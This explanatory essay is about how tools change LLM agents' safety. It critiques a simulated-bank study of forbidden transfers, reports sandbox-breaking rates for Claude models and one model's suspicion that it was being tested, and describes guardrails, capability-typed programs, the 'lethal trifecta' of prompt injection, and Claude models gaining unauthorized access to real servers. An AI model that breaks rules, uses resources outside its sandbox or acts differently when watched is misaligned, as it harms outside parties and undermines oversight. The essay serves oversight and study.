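A tool gives an agent new affordances, but it might also change how well the agent follows its rules. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested this in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and attempts to get around the limit. The researchers tested two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on 50 requests of each of five kinds.

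Each model received every request in three settings, for a total of 1,500 trials. In the first, it could only reply in text. In the second, it had a payment tool that carried out forbidden transfers and recorded them. In the third, the tool blocked forbidden transfers. The table shows how often the models' text broke the rules when they had no tool, and how often they attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when they had one.

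| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tool | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Needing arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Citing authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues emphasize that forbidden transfers rose from 0% without the payment tool to as much as 85% with it. But a model can't make a transfer without the tool, so the first figure had to be 0%, as they acknowledge. A fairer comparison is between the transfers and what the models wrote. For Llama, the difference is still striking, because its text never broke the rules. Mistral's results are more mixed. On emergency requests, it broke the rules in 18% of its text replies and 18% of its trials with the tool. Its violations in text also contradict the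 paper's abstract, which says that both models complied perfectly in text.

A better control would have been to ask the model without the tool to write out the exact transfer it would make. Both versions could then have broken the rule in the same way, so any difference would more clearly be due to the tool.

The models are also old. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Mistral 7B in 2023. Llama broke the rules in 63% of the plain requests, so it may have been bad at applying rules while using tools. An overseer would want to distinguish this from a willingness to ignore rules the model understood.

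Yu and colleagues also compared attempted violations with completed ones. They report that, on requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the tool blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% when the tool allowed them. They conclude that blocking suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. But by their account, the 41% comes from the setting where nothing was blocked, so blocking can't explain the difference.

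A simpler explanation may be that the 100 cases the paper reports combine the two settings, since each had only 50 requests of this kind. Llama could have broken the rule in 41 of the 50 cases in each setting, or 82%. Only the 41 violations in the permissive setting could go through, which is 41% of all 100 cases. The gap would then show only that half of the trials used a tool that blocked violations.

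Recording attempts separately from completed actions is still useful, because a blocked payment or a failed attempt to delete a customer file is evidence of what the agent would do with more access.

Newer models seem to follow rules better when using tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ²-Bench, which includes airline customer service. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. That rate would still be too high for an airline, although the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

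More recent tests also give a reason to judge agents separately from chatbots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, on the company's standard harmlessness tests. Anthropic also tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production. There, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, though it was also the most willing to help with benign and dual-use security work. The standard tests alone would not have revealed the lower refusal rate, but the two sets of tests used different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of having tools.

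### Equal access, unequal tendencies

A sandbox is a closed environment that is meant to keep an agent away from the rest of a computer or network. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the results:

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used something from outside |
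|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If all three models had the same opportunities in the sandbox, they had the same affordances, like the two robots with identical arms. But Mythos 5 used those opportunities almost 13 times as often as Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's measure combines both vocabularies. It includes an action (using), two kinds of object (credentials and files) and a relation (outside the sandbox). The relation excludes the models' ordinary work from the count, and the action excludes scenarios in which such a file existed but the model didn't use it.

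The low rate for Mythos 5.2 is encouraging, but it may not hold in real use. The model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Conversely, one model can have different affordances in different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards block a request in one of these areas, an older Claude model answers instead. An overseer who recorded only the underlying model's name would miss this difference, so the record should also include the product and its permissions.

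### Rules that software can enforce

A hint can influence whether a client asks for approval, but it doesn't restrict what the tool can do. Hong and colleagues studied stronger controls they call symbolic guardrails, which are fixed checks in ordinary software that allow or block an agent's action. A neural guardrail instead uses another AI model to judge whether the action is safe. This can make harmful actions less likely, but it can't guarantee that all of them will be caught.

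One example comes from the airline in τ²-Bench. The agent must not cancel a journey if the customer has already flown part of it. An earlier test gave the agent this rule only in its written instructions, and it could still cancel a flight that had already taken place. As a symbolic guardrail, the rule could be:

allow cancel(booking) only if flown_segments(booking) = 0

The rule specifies an action, an object and a property of the object, which is the same form as the household hazards in *CAPSafe*. It needs all three parts. "Never cancel", for example, would be too strict because many cancellations are legitimate.

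Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety to see how many contained rules precise enough to check. They found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The remaining 15%, about 12 benchmarks, all concerned agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools.

They then examined the requirements in three benchmarks, τ²-Bench, CAR-bench and MedAgentBench. Symbolic guardrails could enforce 74% of these requirements, and 95% of the enforceable ones needed only simple checks, usually on the inputs of a tool call. Simple checks were therefore enough for about 70% of all requirements. These benchmarks had precise rules, so the figure would probably be lower for a general assistant that can browse the web and run any program.

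When the rules were only in their instructions, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues think one reason is that the agent learns from a blocked call what went wrong, so it can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. In household planning, by contrast, GPT-5-mini completed fewer tasks when it checked its own plans.

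An overseer should still check the information that a guardrail uses. If the airline's database does not record that a customer has flown, the rule above will allow the cancellation. A kitchen robot has the same problem when its metal detector misses the spoon.

### Tracking what a program can reach

Checking each call separately doesn't always prevent harm. For example, a company may allow an agent to read its contracts and to send messages, but not to send the contracts to anyone. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called TACIT for such problems. The agent writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Scala, and the compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs.

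A capability in this system is a value in a program that gives access to something, such as a file or the network. (Apollo Research uses the same word for what an AI system could do.) For each part of a program, the compiler works out which capabilities it might use and records them in its type, a short description of what the code takes in and gives back. For example, the type

String ->{f} Unit

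describes code that takes a piece of text, returns no useful value and may use the file f. The type

Text -> Text

describes code that takes in text and returns text without using any capabilities. Programmers call such code pure. It can't write to a file or send a message, whatever text it receives.

Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarize changes in a set of confidential contracts. The database returns each contract in a wrapper called "Classified". The agent can apply only pure code to the contents, and the result stays in a wrapper too. Its program works in four steps:

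1. Fetch the contracts.
2. Compare the matching versions.
3. Have a separate language model, which has no tools and no memory of other requests, summarize the differences.
4. Save the summary.

A person with the right clearance can open the wrapper, but the agent can't. If its program included a step that sent the contents elsewhere, the compiler would reject the program.

In the experiments, agents could write programs in this form with no significant loss in task performance, and the type system reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects. Unlike testing, type checking also covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tries.

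For an overseer, these types are close to a list of affordances for each part of the program. A type includes every capability that the code might use, even ones it never does. An overseer may therefore worry about something that won't happen, but won't overlook a capability unless the compiler or its library has a fault. Jones and colleagues found the opposite pattern in vision-language models, which listed few false affordances but missed many real ones.

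This caution is also why the system doesn't conflict with Franco and Gershenson's proof. The compiler doesn't try to predict exactly which programs are dangerous, and it sometimes rejects harmless ones.

The protection still depends on an object label, because someone has to mark the contracts as classified. If nobody had marked the customer file, the compiler would let a program send it anywhere the agent had permission to send things. Someone also has to set up suitable tools and permissions for each agent. A misleading document could still influence what the agent tries to do, although the agent's programs would have to stay within its capabilities.

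Rejected programs are only weak evidence about an agent's tendencies, because many probably contain ordinary programming mistakes. An overseer would have to look at what a program was meant to do before drawing any conclusion from its rejection.

### Harm from several permitted actions

TACIT can follow information from one step to the next, but most rules about tools apply to one action at a time, so they may allow a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions. Franco and Gershenson make a similar point about groups of agents, which can behave unsafely together even if each agent is safe on its own.

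The risk of a tool also depends on what other tools the agent has. The maintainers of MCP give the example of a tool that searches emails, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. They cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from an attacker's instructions in the content they read, so an agent with all three could send private data to the attacker.

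An overseer's display could deal with this by keeping track of three facts about each session:

- whether the agent has read private data
- whether it has read untrusted content
- whether it can send information out

The software could then require a person's approval for any outgoing message when all three are true. The current MCP hints don't indicate whether a tool reads private data, but some proposed hints are meant to help clients recognize this combination.

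Two of these facts are about past events, so a list of the actions now open to the agent would leave them out. A description of the kitchen could likewise leave out that a plate had come from the oven.

### The same action on a real system

Security testers often try to break into computer systems, which is legitimate if the owner has agreed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

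"Gained access to a server" would not have looked unusual in a log of actions alone, because the tests were meant to measure such skills. The action was unauthorized because of whose server it was. A rule for such an agent therefore has to specify the systems it may act on as well as the actions it may take.

The names also have to be accurate. An overseer who relied on the label "simulation" would have repeated the error in the instructions. A network address is better evidence because it can show that a system is on the public internet, whatever it is called.

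Anthropic used this kind of evidence when it searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Terms for objects quickly narrowed the search, but a reviewer still had to judge what the models had done.

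These incidents are also hard to interpret as evidence of a tendency, because a model that breaks into a system it believes is simulated might not break into one it knows is real. To judge this, an overseer would need a record of how the agent's instructions described the system and of any signs the agent saw that the description was wrong.
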